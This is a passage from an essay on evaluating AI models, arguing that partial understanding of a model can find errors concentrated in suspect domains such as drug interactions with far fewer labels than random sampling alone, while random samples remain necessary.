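Two leading interpretability teams have turned away from complete explanations of models, so evaluators might reasonably stop trying to understand models and rely on random samples instead. Doctors prescribe some medicines because trials show they work, although nobody fully knows how. Similarly, evaluators can use a random sample to estimate a model's accuracy without any theory of the model, and they can calculate the estimate's margin of error.

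This argument is right that evaluators don't need full comprehension, and sampling is enough to measure a model's average accuracy. But when errors are concentrated in a small domain, partial comprehension can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to find them. In the earlier example, a random sample of all the model's confident answers needed 823 labels to reveal the problem with drug interactions. Suppose a team understands the model well enough to name ten suspect domains, one of them drug interactions. People check eight confident answers in each, and the team investigates any domain with three or more errors. This takes 80 labels and has about an 86% chance of catching a listed domain where the model is right half the time. If the model is calibrated in all ten, the risk of a false alarm is about 6%. The team still needs the random sample, because if the list leaves out drug interactions,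 none of the 80 labels will cover them.

Understanding a model also helps when its use changes. A sample covers only the questions people were asking when the evaluators drew it. If users start bringing harder problems, an evaluator who knows that the model's confidence depends on how a problem looks can expect overconfidence before any new labels arrive. Evaluators need to check that expectation after every update, because the new version may behave differently.

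The prediction test can also show that a team doesn't understand a model. If the team predicts confident errors no better than someone who gives every answer the same probability, it shouldn't use its explanations of the model's behaviour to choose which answers people check. In that domain, it should sample answers at random and claim only what the labels support.
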